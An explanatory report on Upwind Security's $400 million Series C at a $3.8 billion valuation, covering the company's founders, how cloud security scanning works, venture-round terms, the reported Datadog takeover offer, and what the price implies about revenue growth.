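# Upwind Security's $400 million funding round at a $3.8 billion valuation

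## What Upwind is, and the terms needed to follow the deal

Upwind Security is a private company that sells software for protecting the programs, data and AI systems that businesses run on rented computers. On 28 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.8 billion. Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm, led the Series C round. Upwind (2026) said the money would support product development and "go-to-market expansion", which mostly means sales and marketing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Upwind secures $400 million to protect AI across endpoints, code, and cloud*, also lists engineering growth as a use of the money. The article reports that every existing investor took part, along with one new investor, Canapi Ventures.

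### The company and its founders

Amiram Shachar, the chief executive, started Upwind in 2022 with Liran Polak, Lavi Ferdman and Tal Zur. Shachar, Polak and Ferdman had served together in Mamram, the Israeli army's computing unit, and in 2015 they founded Spot, a company that cut other companies' cloud bills. Zur was an early engineer at Spot. Cloud providers such as Amazon sell spare server capacity at a steep discount but can take it back at short notice. Spot's software moved customers' programs between these discounted servers so that the programs kept running when a provider took a server back. In an interview for Globes' *Upwind fills vacuum left by Google’s acquisition of Wiz*, Shachar traced the idea to a server project that he had expected to cost $20,000 but was billed $300,000 for.

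NetApp, a US data-storage company, bought Spot in 2020 for a reported $450 million, and the founders' move from costs to security began there. NetApp's security team ran scanners over Spot's software and gave the founders thousands of possible flaws to fix. Shachar thought this would stop all work on new features for a year, but his engineers found that many of the flaws mattered far less than the scan results indicated. This account comes from *How Upwind Is Taking on Cybersecurity Giants*, a profile by Greylock, one of Upwind's investors, and it makes a convenient founding story. It does match what Upwind went on to sell, a product that helps customers pick the few dangerous flaws out of a very long list.

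Greylock also writes that nearly all of 60 Spot employees followed the founders to the new company. Those 60 can't have been Spot's whole staff, since about 200 people worked there when it was sold, according to Calcalist's *Spot.io founders raise $28M for secret cyber startup*. All four founders still had senior jobs at Upwind in July 2026, when Calcalist's *CyberArk veteran and former IDF cyber chief joins unicorn Upwind* listed Zur as technology chief, Polak as chief architect and Ferdman as head of growth.

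Journalists describe Upwind's nationality in different but compatible ways. SecurityWeek's *Upwind Raises $250 Million at $1.5 Billion Valuation* puts its headquarters in San Francisco, while the outlet's 2023 article *Investors Betting Big on Upwind for CNAPP Tech* calls it an "Israeli startup". Scheer (2024), *U.S.-Israeli cloud security firm Upwind raises $100 million*, written for Reuters, calls it "U.S.-Israeli", and The Jerusalem Post calls it "Israeli-founded". The head office is in San Francisco, the founders met in the Israeli army, the company has offices in Israel, and Shachar divides his time between homes in both countries. Datelines don't settle the question, since Upwind announced its first acquisition, in April 2025, from San Francisco and the Series C from New York.

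Headcount figures are patchy. Greylock's profile, from around the end of 2024, lists a team of 120. Upwind announced with its Series A that it planned to double its staff to nearly 300, which implies it had closer to 150 employees at the time. By January 2026 it had more than 300, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited The Wall Street Journal. The only later figure is 413, in September 2026, from Startupim's *Upwind*, a startup database entry and a weaker source than the others.

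Greylock's profile listed Wix, Bill.com, Ping Identity, Booking.com and Abnormal Security as customers. In January 2026 Upwind named Siemens, Peloton, Roku and the digital bank Nubank. The October announcement kept Siemens, Roku and Nubank, added the used-car dealer Carvana and the software firms Supabase and ClickUp, and gave the total as "hundreds of organizations". By November Upwind's homepage also showed the logos of H&M, Patagonia and the car-rental company Sixt. A logo indicates that some part of a company uses the product, but not how much the company pays or how many of its machines the software covers.

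### What cloud security has to deal with

Suppose a small online shop sells bicycle parts and rents all its servers from Amazon Web Services. It runs one program to build its web pages, another to take payments and a third to resize product photos. Each is a cloud workload, the industry term for a program, a container (a program packaged with whatever it needs to run) or a virtual machine running on rented computers. The shop keeps the photos and its customers' invoices in a storage bucket, an online folder whose settings determine who can open it.

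The shop's cloud setup can be compromised without anyone being very careless. The photo program relies on a free library written by a stranger, and researchers could discover that a specially made picture can make the library run commands on the server. Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, and publicly listed ones carry a CVE number. An employee who wants the photos to appear on the site could make the whole bucket public, which would let anyone who finds the address read the invoices. A developer could also paste the shop's access key, in effect a long password that lets software give orders to the cloud account, into code on a public website. A thief could then copy the key and use it, and Amazon's computers would treat the thief's orders as the shop's.

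The shop, not Amazon, is responsible for all of these. Under what cloud providers call shared responsibility, the provider looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer's machines from another's, while the customer is responsible for its own code, settings, keys and data. The division varies a little by service. If the shop rents a ready-made database, for instance, Amazon also keeps the database software up to date, but the shop is still responsible for the settings and keys. Upwind and its rivals sell products for the customer's share of this work.

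One way to check that side is snapshot scanning, or agentless scanning. Every night, for example, a scanner requests the account's settings from Amazon, copies the servers' disks and examines the copies somewhere else. The shop installs nothing on its servers, its programs don't slow down, and the scan covers even a forgotten test server. In the morning the owner has a list that includes the public bucket, the flawed photo library and very likely several hundred other flawed libraries. Most of those are never loaded by any program, but a copy of a disk doesn't show which ones. A thief who breaks in after lunch and leaves by three is also gone before the next scan, and a workload that exists for ten minutes may never appear in one. Such brief workloads are common in the cloud because developers add and remove workloads all the time, as SiliconANGLE's *Upwind reels in $300M for its automated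 cloud security platform* (2026) points out.

The alternative is to watch at runtime, meaning while the software is running. To do this, the shop installs a sensor on each server. The industry usually calls it an "agent", which is now easily confused with an AI agent. Upwind's sensor uses eBPF, a Linux feature for recording events inside the operating system. A sensor can record which libraries the photo program actually loads and which connections it opens. If a program that has only handled pictures suddenly opens a command line and contacts an unknown address, the owner can get an alert while it is happening. The same records help the shop prioritize the long list from the night before, because a flawed library in a running program that accepts pictures from strangers needs attention before one that sits unused on a disk.

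The drawback is that someone has to install the sensor on every server, often someone outside the security team. In a post on its Series A, Upwind recalled security leaders saying that such software was unnecessary, and that even if they wanted it, they couldn't install it without help from other teams.

A thief who uses the stolen key from a laptop at home to download the bucket never touches the shop's servers, so a sensor there has nothing to record. The traces are in Amazon's log of account activity. For this reason, no serious product relies on sensors alone. Upwind's also checks settings and combines what the sensors record with activity in the cloud account. The industry calls this bundle a cloud-native application protection platform, or CNAPP. Upwind describes itself as "runtime-first", meaning that evidence from running software should decide which findings rank highest.

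### How to read a venture round

In a venture round, a private company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The shares don't trade on an exchange, so the company negotiates the price and other terms, usually with one firm, the lead investor, which tends to invest the most. Other investors then buy on the same terms. Rounds are named seed, Series A, Series B and so on. Early investors often get board seats. Partners from Cyberstarts, Greylock and Leaders Fund sit on Upwind's board, according to the company's about page.

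Upwind's $3.8 billion valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. Investors paid $400 million for about a tenth of the company. The exact percentage depends on whether the valuation includes the new cash, which Upwind did not specify in its announcement. If it does, as such figures usually do, the investors got 400/3,800, or 10.5%, and valued the existing business at $3.4 billion. If it doesn't, they got 9.5% and the company was worth $4.2 billion after the deal. New shares also tend to carry rights that the founders' and employees' shares lack, such as being first in line for the proceeds if someone buys the company, so applying the newest price to every share somewhat overstates the company's value.

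Bessemer led Upwind's Series B in January 2026, so the price it agreed to in October raised the paper value of shares it already held. This is common and legitimate, but a new lead investor with no existing shares would have been a more independent check on the price.

Investors in software companies mostly judge a price against annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscription contracts in force on a given day. ARR is easily confused with revenue, but the two can differ widely. If a customer signs a one-year contract for $120,000 on 1 October, ARR rises by $120,000 that day. By the end of December, the seller has booked only $30,000 in revenue from the contract, because it has delivered three months of service. ARR runs well ahead of booked revenue at a fast-growing company because many of its contracts are new.

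Revenue and ARR figures for the same year can differ and both be right. Globes' *Upwind set to raise $300m at $3.8b valuation* (2026) puts Upwind's 2025 revenue at less than $20 million, while Globes' *Salesforce Ventures invests in Upwind at $1.6b valuation* puts its ARR for that year at more than $20 million. Coverage of the Series C does not keep the two measures distinct. Upwind announced that its revenue had quadrupled in 2026, but Globes' *Upwind raises $400m at $3.8b valuation* (2026) reports that its ARR quadrupled.

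### Five rounds in four years

Upwind raised its first money quickly. In *Building the Next Wave of Cloud Security* (Shachar, 2026), the founder recalls that Gili Raanan of Cyberstarts took 45 minutes to decide, and recalls meeting Greylock, Leaders Fund and Penny Jar, the fund of basketball player Stephen Curry, on the same weekend.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Total raised |
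|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | about November 2022 | $30 million | Greylock, Cyberstarts and Leaders Fund | about $100 million (calculated) | $30 million |
| Second round (no letter) | 5 September 2023 | $50 million | – | about $300 million | $80 million |
| Series A | 2 December 2024 | $100 million | Craft Ventures | about $900 million | $180 million |
| Series B | 26 January 2026 | $250 million | Bessemer | $1.5 billion | $430 million |
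| Series C | 28 October 2026 | $400 million | Bessemer | $3.8 billion | about $830 million |

The five amounts add up to the final total given in *Cloud security startup Upwind raises $400M at $3.8B valuation as revenue quadruples* (Riley, 2026). Upwind raised $650 million of that total in 2026.

The figures in the early rows are less certain than those in the later ones. The seed figure and its date come from Shachar (2023), *$80M in 12 months to Power Cloud Security with Runtime*, a September 2023 post that places the seed round ten months earlier. Calcalist, which broke the news of the round while the company was still operating in secret, reported $28 million. Upwind did not disclose a valuation for the Series A. Scheer reported about $900 million, citing a source close to the deal who said this was triple the valuation of a year before, which implies roughly $300 million for the 2023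 round. Calcalist reported that the valuation had also tripled between the first two rounds, which is the basis for the $100 million seed valuation. Other estimates for the Series A go as low as $800 million, in Calcalist's *Cyber startup Upwind joins unicorn club with $250 million Series B*. For the Series B, Globes has twice reported $1.6 billion, but Upwind and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Bessemer on the deal, both give $1.5 billion.

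Upwind announced its $100 million Series A on 2 December 2024, and Scheer reported it the same day, so any source that dates the round to January 2025 is wrong. Globes' *Upwind Security raises $100m at $900m valuation* calls the same round a Series B, presumably because an earlier round, in 2023, had no letter.

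## How the funding round came about, and the takeover offer it replaced

### The first talks with Datadog

Fifteen months before the Series C, Upwind was reportedly close to selling itself to Datadog for about a quarter of the valuation in that round. Datadog is an American company whose software monitors businesses' servers, databases and applications. On 22 July 2025, Globes' *Datadog in advanced talks to buy Israeli co Upwind Security* cited unnamed people close to the matter, who said the price could reach $1 billion, probably in a mix of cash and Datadog shares. *Datadog in talks to acquire Upwind for $1 billion*, published by CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, gave the same estimate.

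The two businesses fit together fairly well, since both collect data from running servers and Datadog wanted a larger place in cloud security. Investing.com's *Datadog stock price target reiterated at $171 amid Upwind acquisition talks* (2025) noted that the deal would have been the largest purchase in Datadog's history. Datadog could easily have afforded the $1 billion price, which was about 2% of its market value at the time.

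$1 billion was only 11% more than the roughly $900 million valuation at which investors had bought shares seven months earlier. The talks produced no deal, and no source reports who ended them or why, so the July 2025 talks can't be counted as a first refusal by Upwind.

Six months later, investors were offering a better price than Datadog had. CTech's *Cyber startup Upwind in talks to raise $250 million-plus* put the valuation at $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The Series B that Upwind announced the following week, on 26 January 2026, valued it at $1.5 billion. Techzine's *Upwind raises $300M at a valuation of $3.8B* says that Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the software company Salesforce, put in tens of millions of dollars shortly afterwards at a valuation of $1.6 billion. That probably explains why Globes gives $1.6 billion as the Series B valuation. The timing is a little odd,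 though, because Upwind's January announcement had already named Salesforce Ventures as a participant.

### From $300 million to $400 million

The first public figures for the Series C came from a leak. On 2 September 2026 Globes reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Upwind was about to complete a $300 million round led by Bessemer at a $3.8 billion valuation. Upwind did not respond. Pulse 2.0's *Upwind Security Reportedly Raising $300 Million At $3.8 Billion Valuation* attributes the same figures to a Bloomberg report.

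Other outlets soon named a second lead investor, TCV, which had first invested in Upwind in its Series A. SiliconANGLE, citing a CTech report, wrote on 3 September that Bessemer and TCV had led the round and that Upwind "has raised" the $300 million. Techzine also treated the money as already raised. Upwind announced the close eight weeks later, at $400 million.

On 22 October, Globes' *Upwind rejects $4b acquisition offer* (2026) reported that Upwind was completing a $300 million round, but also that it had planned to raise $400 million in a round led by TCV and Bessemer. On 28 October, Upwind announced a $400 million round led by Bessemer alone, with TCV taking part as an existing investor.

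The round grew by a third, from $300 million to $400 million, while the valuation stayed at $3.8 billion. The effect on existing shareholders depends on whether that valuation includes the new cash. If it does, $300 million would have bought 7.9% of Upwind and $400 million bought 10.5%, and the value put on the existing business fell from $3.5 billion to $3.4 billion. If it doesn't, the price per share stayed the same and Upwind sold more shares.

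Riley points out the extra $100 million, but no source explains it. Investors may have asked for more shares after hearing of Datadog's interest, or Upwind may have wanted a larger reserve, but these are guesses. No source explains the change in TCV's role either. TCV may have reduced its part, or the reports naming it as co-leader may have been wrong from the start. The Globes report of 2 September, one of the earliest, named only Bessemer, which somewhat supports the second explanation.

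Whether TCV co-led the round matters mainly as evidence about the price. A co-leader normally helps negotiate the price, so a second leader would have provided a second opinion on whether Upwind was worth $3.8 billion, although TCV, like Bessemer, already owned shares.

### The investors

Upwind named thirteen investors in the final round. Only Canapi Ventures was new.

| Investor | Earlier investment in Upwind | Part in the Series C |
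|---|---|---|
| Bessemer Venture Partners | Led the Series B | Leader |
| Canapi Ventures | None | **New investor** |
| Cyberstarts, Greylock, Leaders Fund | Shareholders before the Series A | Participants |
| Craft Ventures | Led the Series A | Participant |
| TCV, Alta Park Capital | Joined in the Series A | Participants |
| Cerca Partners, Swish Ventures, Penny Jar Capital | Shareholders before the Series B | Participants |
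| Salesforce Ventures, Picture Capital | Joined in the Series B | Participants |

Upwind has not disclosed how much each firm invested, so Canapi could have supplied most of the extra $100 million or very little of it. Its participation is therefore limited evidence about the price, even though it was the only buyer without an existing stake that would gain value from a higher valuation.

The other twelve firms' willingness to buy again is weaker evidence than it looks. They know the company's accounts better than outsiders do, and they put in money. But a higher price also raises the paper value of the shares they already own, and a firm that sits out a round risks making its existing investment look bad.

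### How solid the report of the offer is

An offer from an outside buyer would be a better test of the price. In October, The Information's *Datadog Offered $4 Billion to Buy Cloud Security Startup ‘Upwind’* reported that Datadog had "recently" offered nearly $4 billion, citing one person with direct knowledge of the talks. The article also said that Upwind had received other takeover approaches.

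Globes, citing The Information, reported on 22 October that Upwind had refused a takeover offer. On the day the round closed, Globes added that Datadog had pursued Upwind for several months and that its offer was close to the round's $3.8 billion valuation. The newspaper took the completed round as a sign that Upwind had decided against the sale.

Upwind has confirmed the amount, the valuation, the lead investor and the names of the investors, but its announcement did not mention Datadog. The accounts of the offer, its size, the refusal and the 2025 talks come from press reports.

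The offer is probably real, since unnamed sources have been fairly reliable about Upwind's finances. They gave the right range for the Series B before the company announced it, and the right valuation for the Series C eight weeks early, though they got the final amount wrong. The exact price is less certain because the original wording was "nearly $4 billion", which fits $3.85 billion about as well as $3.95 billion. Headlines then rounded it to "$4 billion". People on Upwind's side of the talks would also have had a reason to publicise a high bid while the company was still raising money.

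Newspapers printed the $3.8 billion figure seven weeks before they reported Datadog's offer, so Upwind did not put the round together in the days after the offer was reported. Globes describes an offer made around the time of the round, which suggests Upwind was weighing both at once.

This makes Datadog's bid a less independent check on the price. The published accounts don't say when Datadog bid. If it bid after 2 September, it could have read in the press what investors were about to pay, and a much lower offer would have had little chance. The bid would still show that Datadog thought Upwind was worth roughly that much to it, but not that it had arrived at the figure on its own. If it bid before September, the bid is stronger evidence of Upwind's value.

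### Why a $4 billion sale and a $3.8 billion round are different bargains

A sale and a funding round pay different parties, so the $200 million gap between Datadog's offer and the round's valuation is not extra money that Upwind turned down. In a sale, Datadog would have bought out every shareholder, including the founders, the investors and any employees with shares. They would have received cash, or perhaps a mix of cash and Datadog shares, which they could have sold on the stock exchange. It is not known how Datadog proposed to pay in 2026.

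The $400 million went to Upwind. Companies sometimes let founders or employees sell some of their shares during a large round, but Upwind has not announced any such sales. As far as is publicly known, the existing shareholders still hold their shares and bear the risk of a fall in their value.

For existing shareholders, it is fairer to compare the offer with the company's value before the new investment. A $4 billion offer was about 18% above that value if the $3.8 billion valuation includes the $400 million raised, and only about 5% above it if it doesn't.

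Take an employee who owned 0.1% of Upwind just before the round, and suppose that the valuation includes the new cash and Datadog's offer was a full $4 billion:

- In a sale, the employee would have received about $4 million before tax and any cost of exercising share options.
- After the round, the new shares reduce the employee's stake to about 0.09%. At the round's price it is worth $3.4 million on paper.

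That smaller stake would pay $4 million if someone later bought Upwind for about $4.5 billion. At that price the employee would only break even, with no return for waiting. To earn 15% a year over a three-year wait, the employee would need a sale at about $6.8 billion. Further funding rounds would raise the required price, because each would shrink the stake again.

### Who gets paid first

New investors' shares usually come with a liquidation preference, the right to receive a set amount from a sale or winding-up of the company before ordinary shareholders receive anything. With a simple "1x" preference, that amount equals what the investors paid. In a sale, they will either take that amount or convert their shares into ordinary ones and take their percentage of the price, whichever is more.

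Suppose the Series C investors have a 1x liquidation preference on their $400 million and own 10.5% of Upwind, that no other preferences apply, and that the company has no debt.

| Upwind later sells for | Value of the preference | Value of a 10.5% stake | Series C investors take | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $400 million | $105 million | $400 million | $600 million |
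| $8 billion | $400 million | $842 million | $842 million | about $7.16 billion |

In a $1 billion sale, the new investors would get all their money back even though Upwind had lost almost three-quarters of its value. The other shareholders, who own 89.5% of the company, would receive 60% of the proceeds. In an $8 billion sale, the preference would make no difference because the investors would make more by converting to common shares. Converting is worth more at any price above $3.8 billion, where their 10.5% stake is worth $400 million.

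Earlier investors may have the same right. If the Series B investors also had a 1x preference on their $250 million, they would use it in a $1 billion sale, because their stake would be worth only about $150 million. The two groups would take $650 million, leaving $350 million for everyone else, who would hold about three-quarters of the shares.

These are only examples, because Upwind has not disclosed the terms of its shares. Some investors negotiate more than their money back, or a preference plus a share of what is left, and either would leave the founders and employees with less in a poor sale. Simple 1x preferences would not have mattered in a $4 billion sale before the Series C, because every earlier round was at a much lower valuation and all the investors would have gained by converting.

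### Whether Upwind should have sold

The main argument for selling is certainty. Investors who had paid $250 million in January would have received about $667 million in October, assuming Datadog paid the full $4 billion. The argument is stronger for an employee with most of their savings in Upwind shares, who, unlike a venture fund, cannot easily make up a loss on Upwind with gains elsewhere. Upwind also did not yet have the revenue that would normally support a $4 billion price.

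An offer this large also depends on the buyer's circumstances. Datadog's market value roughly doubled between July 2025 and October 2026, to about $100 billion, which made a $4 billion purchase much easier. It could drop out as a bidder if its share price fell or it decided to build its own product. Globes predicts that Datadog will hire more people in Israel to speed up its own development now that Upwind has refused. Datadog has not announced such a plan, but turning down a buyer does carry the risk that it can become a stronger competitor.

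The best argument for staying independent is how much Upwind's value rose after the first talks. Someone with 10% of the company in July 2025 would have received $100 million from a $1 billion sale. The next two rounds would have diluted that holding to about 7.5%, but it would be worth about $283 million at the October price. This assumes that both rounds' valuations include the new cash, and it ignores any shares issued to staff since July.

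Selling to Datadog could also have produced part of that gain. If Datadog had paid entirely in its own shares, the seller's $100 million would have grown to nearly $200 million by October 2026, based on the rise in Datadog's market value, and those shares would have been easy to sell. The advantage of staying independent is therefore closer to $90 million than to $183 million, and it is still unrealized.

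According to Globes, Upwind's investors and founders believe that the company has momentum and that its value will keep rising, and its revenue growth in 2026 gives them some reason to. They had also talked about staying for the long term. In January, Shachar wrote of working on cloud security for "the next, at least, 20 years". In the Series B announcement, TCV's Morgan Gerlak described Upwind as a company that could "compound over decades", and Gideon Hayden of Leaders Fund said that his firm had "doubled down" whenever it had the chance to invest more. Such statements are common in funding announcements, and many of the people who make them later sell, but refusing the takeover offer is consistent with them.

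The founders may also find it easier to wait than most, because they had already sold Spot to NetApp and Upwind was not their first chance at a large payout. The $400 million in new cash also makes the company less dependent on the next offer. The Information mentions other approaches, which suggests there could be one.

Investors were still paying similar prices for security companies five weeks after the round closed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Belgium’s Aikido Security raises $370M at $4B valuation for AI cyber defence*, reported on 3 December that Aikido's valuation had quadrupled since January. This is mildly reassuring for Upwind's shareholders because it suggests the October price was not a one-off. It also means much of the rise may have come from investors' enthusiasm for the whole industry, which Upwind does not control.

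The refusal looks like a reasonable bet for the investors, who own shares in many companies and probably have a liquidation preference to protect them if the company sells for less. It is harder to judge for the employees, who would need a later sale at around $4.5 billion to match the reported offer. Nobody has disclosed whether they had any say in the decision.

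## What the $3.8 billion valuation assumes about revenue

Whether anyone will pay $4.5 billion for Upwind depends mostly on how fast its revenue grows, and outsiders know little about it. Upwind publishes growth rates without dollar amounts. Almost every dollar figure comes from Globes, whose articles rely partly on unnamed sources.

### The published figures

At its Series B in January, Upwind claimed that its revenue had grown 900% in a year, or tenfold. A longer version of the announcement, in Help Net Security's *Upwind secures $250 million to expand runtime-first cloud security for AI workloads*, measures this growth from the $100 million round of December 2024. It also reports 200% "logo growth", meaning that the number of customers had tripled. In October, Upwind claimed that its revenue had quadrupled in 2026.

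| Published in 2026 | Figure | Measure given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Up 900% in a year | Revenue | Upwind |
| 24 March | More than $20 million in 2025 | ARR | Globes |
| 2 September | Less than $20 million in 2025 | Revenue | Globes |
| 2 September | $50–60 million so far in 2026 | Revenue | Globes |
| 2 September | Possibly $100 million by the end of 2026 | ARR | Globes, citing unnamed sources |
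| 28 October | Quadrupled in 2026 | Revenue | Upwind |
| 28 October | Quadrupled since January; estimated at $80 million or more | ARR | Globes |

The figures for 2025 and October are consistent, since four times a figure just under or just over $20 million is close to $80 million. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Globes may have reached its $80 million estimate by the same multiplication.

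The January claim also implies that revenue was only about $2 million in 2024, if it rose tenfold to about $20 million the following year.

### Why the September figure is probably ARR

The $50–60 million that Globes reported in September is too high to be booked revenue. If Upwind's ARR rose evenly from $20 million at the start of January to $80 million at the end of October, or by $6 million a month, it would have reached $68 million by the end of August and averaged $44 million over those eight months. Eight months at that average yearly rate comes to about $29 million of revenue, roughly half of what Globes reported.

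To book $50 million in revenue by the end of August, Upwind would have needed an average ARR of $75 million over those eight months. If its ARR started at $20 million and rose evenly, it would have had to reach $130 million by September. But the sources in the same article only hoped for $100 million by the end of the year. Large one-off sales could explain the gap, but nobody has reported any.

The September figure makes sense if it refers to ARR. ARR would have been about $61 million at the end of August if it grew by a constant percentage each month rather than a constant amount. The forecast of $100 million by December is also plausible. ARR was $80 million at the end of October, and by the end of December it would reach $92 million if it kept rising by $6 million a month, or about $106 million if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

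Upwind's own claim is less clear. Riley reports that revenue quadrupled "so far in 2026", which suggests a comparison with the start of the year, and so a measure like ARR. The claim could also be true of booked revenue. If ARR rose evenly from $2 million to $20 million during 2025, Upwind booked about $11 million that year. With the even growth described above, it booked about $42 million in the first ten months of 2026, nearly four times as much.

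The claim could be accurate either way, but a $3.8 billion valuation is a much higher multiple of $42 million than of $80 million. Even if ARR reaches $100 million by the end of December, booked revenue for all of 2026 would be only about $57 million. These estimates are rough because ARR at a young company tends to jump when a large customer signs.

### What investors paid for each dollar of ARR

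The multiple depends a little on whether the $3.8 billion includes the new cash (post-money) or excludes it (pre-money). If the valuation is post-money, the Series C investors own 10.5% of the company and valued the existing business at 42.5 times an ARR of $80 million. If it is pre-money, they own 9.5% and valued the business at 47.5 times ARR. This difference is fairly small compared with the uncertainty about ARR. The table below divides each reported valuation by the best available ARR figure.

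| Point in time | Valuation | ARR | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, December 2024 | about $900 million | about $2 million (calculated) | about 450 |
| Series B, January 2026 | $1.5 billion | just over $20 million | just under 75 |
| First report of the Series C price, September 2026 | $3.8 billion | $50–60 million | 63–76 |
| Series C announcement, October 2026 | $3.8 billion | $80 million | 47.5 |
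| End of 2026, if the forecast holds | $3.8 billion | $100 million | 38 |

The Series A multiple is the least reliable because it is calculated backwards from a growth claim. A multiple that high means little anyway, since investors at that stage are paying for a product and a team. The Series B valuation was more than 75 times 2025 revenue, which was below $20 million, and less than 75 times ARR, which was above $20 million.

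The $1.6 billion valuation that Globes uses for early 2026 would be about 80 times revenue. In March, Globes called it "an especially high valuation" for a startup of Upwind's size.

The Series C was more expensive when investors agreed to it than the October multiple of 47.5 suggests. Globes had reported the $3.8 billion valuation by 2 September, when ARR was probably $50–60 million. At that level, investors were paying 63 to 76 times ARR, close to what they had paid in January. The multiple then fell because ARR grew for another eight weeks while the valuation stayed the same.

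ARR growth also explains most of the jump in valuation from $1.5 billion to $3.8 billion. The valuation rose about 2.5 times between January and September, and ARR rose between 2.5 and 3 times. Investors paid about the same multiple of ARR in both rounds, even though Upwind's growth had slowed from tenfold in a year to fourfold in ten months. Slower growth would normally bring a lower multiple.

### The growth that would justify the price

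A valuation of 47.5 times ARR makes sense only if ARR keeps growing very quickly. For the Series C investors to triple their money in five years, a return of about 25% a year, Upwind would have to be worth $11.4 billion by late 2031. This assumes that $3.8 billion is the post-money valuation and that Upwind issues no more shares.

The multiple will probably be much lower by then. Buyers pay a high multiple because they expect ARR to grow quickly, and growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. At a multiple of 10, a value of $11.4 billion requires ARR of $1.14 billion, just over 14 times the October figure. ARR would have to grow by about 70% a year for five years to reach that.

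| Multiple in 2031 | ARR needed to be worth $3.8 billion | Growth per year | ARR needed to be worth $11.4 billion | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $380 million | 37% | $1.14 billion | 70% |
| 20 | $190 million | 19% | $570 million | 48% |
| 32 | $119 million | 8% | $356 million | 35% |

If Upwind is valued at 10 times revenue, its revenue must grow 37% a year for investors to get their money back. A fall in that multiple can cancel out several years of good sales. Upwind has little control over the multiple, which depends on interest rates and on what investors think of the whole industry.

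Dilution makes the target harder to reach. If new shares for staff and later investors shrink the Series C stake by a fifth, Upwind has to be worth $14.25 billion for these investors to triple their money. Revenue would then have to grow about 78% a year at a revenue multiple of 10, or 55% at a multiple of 20. If the $3.8 billion is pre-money, the starting valuation is $4.2 billion, and revenue would have to grow about 74% a year at a multiple of 10, before any dilution.

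Few companies grow at a steady rate, and Upwind wouldn't have to. Growth of 150%, 90%, 60%, 45% and 35% in successive years would take ARR from $80 million to about $1.19 billion. If ARR only doubled in the first year and the later growth rates stayed the same, it would reach about $950 million. At a valuation of 10 times ARR, investors would then have made 2.5 times their money instead of three.

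### How the price compares with others

Wiz is the obvious comparison, since it sells a similar product and Google agreed to pay $32 billion for it. According to Citi, Wiz was "on a path toward $1B in ARR" (annual recurring revenue) when Google signed the deal in early 2025. Its ARR was therefore below $1 billion, which makes the price more than 32 times ARR.

It isn't clear how much more. Wiz's multiple would equal Upwind's 47.5 if Wiz had about $674 million of ARR at the signing, and the bank's wording allows for a higher or lower figure. Press reports put Wiz's ARR at $350 million in spring 2024. Dividing $32 billion by $350 million gives a multiple of 91, which is misleading because Wiz grew for about another year before the deal.

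Google bought all of Wiz, and buyers usually pay extra for control. Upwind's investors got about a tenth of a much smaller company, so a similar multiple would be a relatively high price for them. But Upwind's ARR quadrupled in ten months from a low base, and Wiz was probably too large by 2025 to grow that fast.

Datadog is the most relevant listed company because it wanted to buy Upwind. Its $100 billion market value is about 37 times its reported 2024 revenue of roughly $2.7 billion. Its revenue has almost certainly risen since then, so 37 is a ceiling on its multiple in October 2026. The calculation uses booked revenue, but even this ceiling is below Upwind's multiple of 47.5. Datadog's shareholders can also sell their stock on any trading day, while Upwind's investors may have to wait years.

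Other private rounds of 2026 are less helpful because the published reports don't pair a valuation with an ARR figure. *NinjaOne raises $400M+ for its endpoint management platform* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that NinjaOne, which helps IT departments manage computers, had already passed $500 million in ARR in 2025 and had become profitable. The report doesn't give a valuation, so there is no multiple to compare, but it does show how much more revenue NinjaOne had than Upwind when its investors put in only slightly more money.

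Glow, a startup that protects employees' computers from risky AI tools, is at the other extreme. It raised $180 million at a $1.2 billion valuation in July, partly to launch its first products, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI-native endpoint security startup Glow is born a unicorn after raising $180M* (2026). Upwind's valuation looks almost cautious by comparison. The two valuations are not fully independent, though, because Cyberstarts, which co-led Glow's round, and Swish Ventures, which took part, also own shares in Upwind.

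Upwind's growth explains part of its valuation, but the company also sold shares when investors were putting unusually large sums into cybersecurity. CTech counted $5.26 billion of investment in cybersecurity companies worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, the most in four years. The Information described Datadog's offer as a sign of "white-hot interest" in such companies.

### The case for paying for growth

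Upwind's investors expect customers to replace the first generation of cloud security tools. Robinson, Dholakia and colleagues (2026) make this argument for Bessemer in *Securing the next generation of cloud and AI workloads with Upwind*. They write that early tools took snapshots of fairly static servers, while today's cloud systems consist of containers and services that change constantly. Salesforce Ventures expects the "next category-defining company" to be the one that closes the runtime gap. If the investors are right, Upwind can take customers from older products as well as find new ones, and its growth could last longer than its present size suggests.

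The market looks big enough. The Series B announcement cites a forecast by Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, that yearly spending on products like Upwind's will grow about 28% a year to reach $18.79 billion by 2029. At that rate, the market would be worth about $9 billion in 2026, and Upwind's $80 million is just under 1% of that. If the same growth continued to 2031, an ARR of $1.14 billion would be less than 4% of the market, which is ambitious but would not require Upwind to dominate the industry.

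If Upwind kept its present market share and grew with the market by 28% a year, its ARR would be about $275 million in 2031. At a multiple of 10, the company would be worth $2.75 billion, and the Series C investors would have lost more than a quarter of their money on paper. They need Upwind to take a lot of business from its rivals. Market growth forecasts also tend to be optimistic, and companies choose which ones to quote in their announcements.

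Some evidence suggests that Upwind can sell more to each customer. In the year before the Series B, its revenue rose tenfold while its customer count tripled, so revenue per customer rose about 3.3-fold. Elliott Robinson of Bessemer, quoted by Help Net Security, described Upwind as "used as a true platform", meaning that customers rely on it for many security jobs. Selling more to existing customers can be a cheaper way to grow than finding new ones. But a few very large contracts could also explain the increase, and the announcement doesn't break down revenue by contract size.

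Venture investors also don't need the typical outcome to be good, because a fund can lose money on most of its companies and still profit if one or two return many times what it paid. A sale at Wiz's price of $32 billion would be worth more than eight times the Series C valuation. If we ignore dilution and assume every other outcome is worthless, investors would need a 12% chance of such a sale to break even on average, and about a 36% chance to triple their money.

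The first of those numbers doesn't seem absurd for a fast-growing company in the same business. The second seems far too high, although outcomes between zero and $32 billion would also contribute to the return. Citi argues that the Wiz sale made investors willing to write larger cheques earlier, in the hope of outcomes on that scale. That may be sensible, but many investors learned the same lesson at the same time, and competition between them raises the price of every company that could plausibly be the next Wiz.

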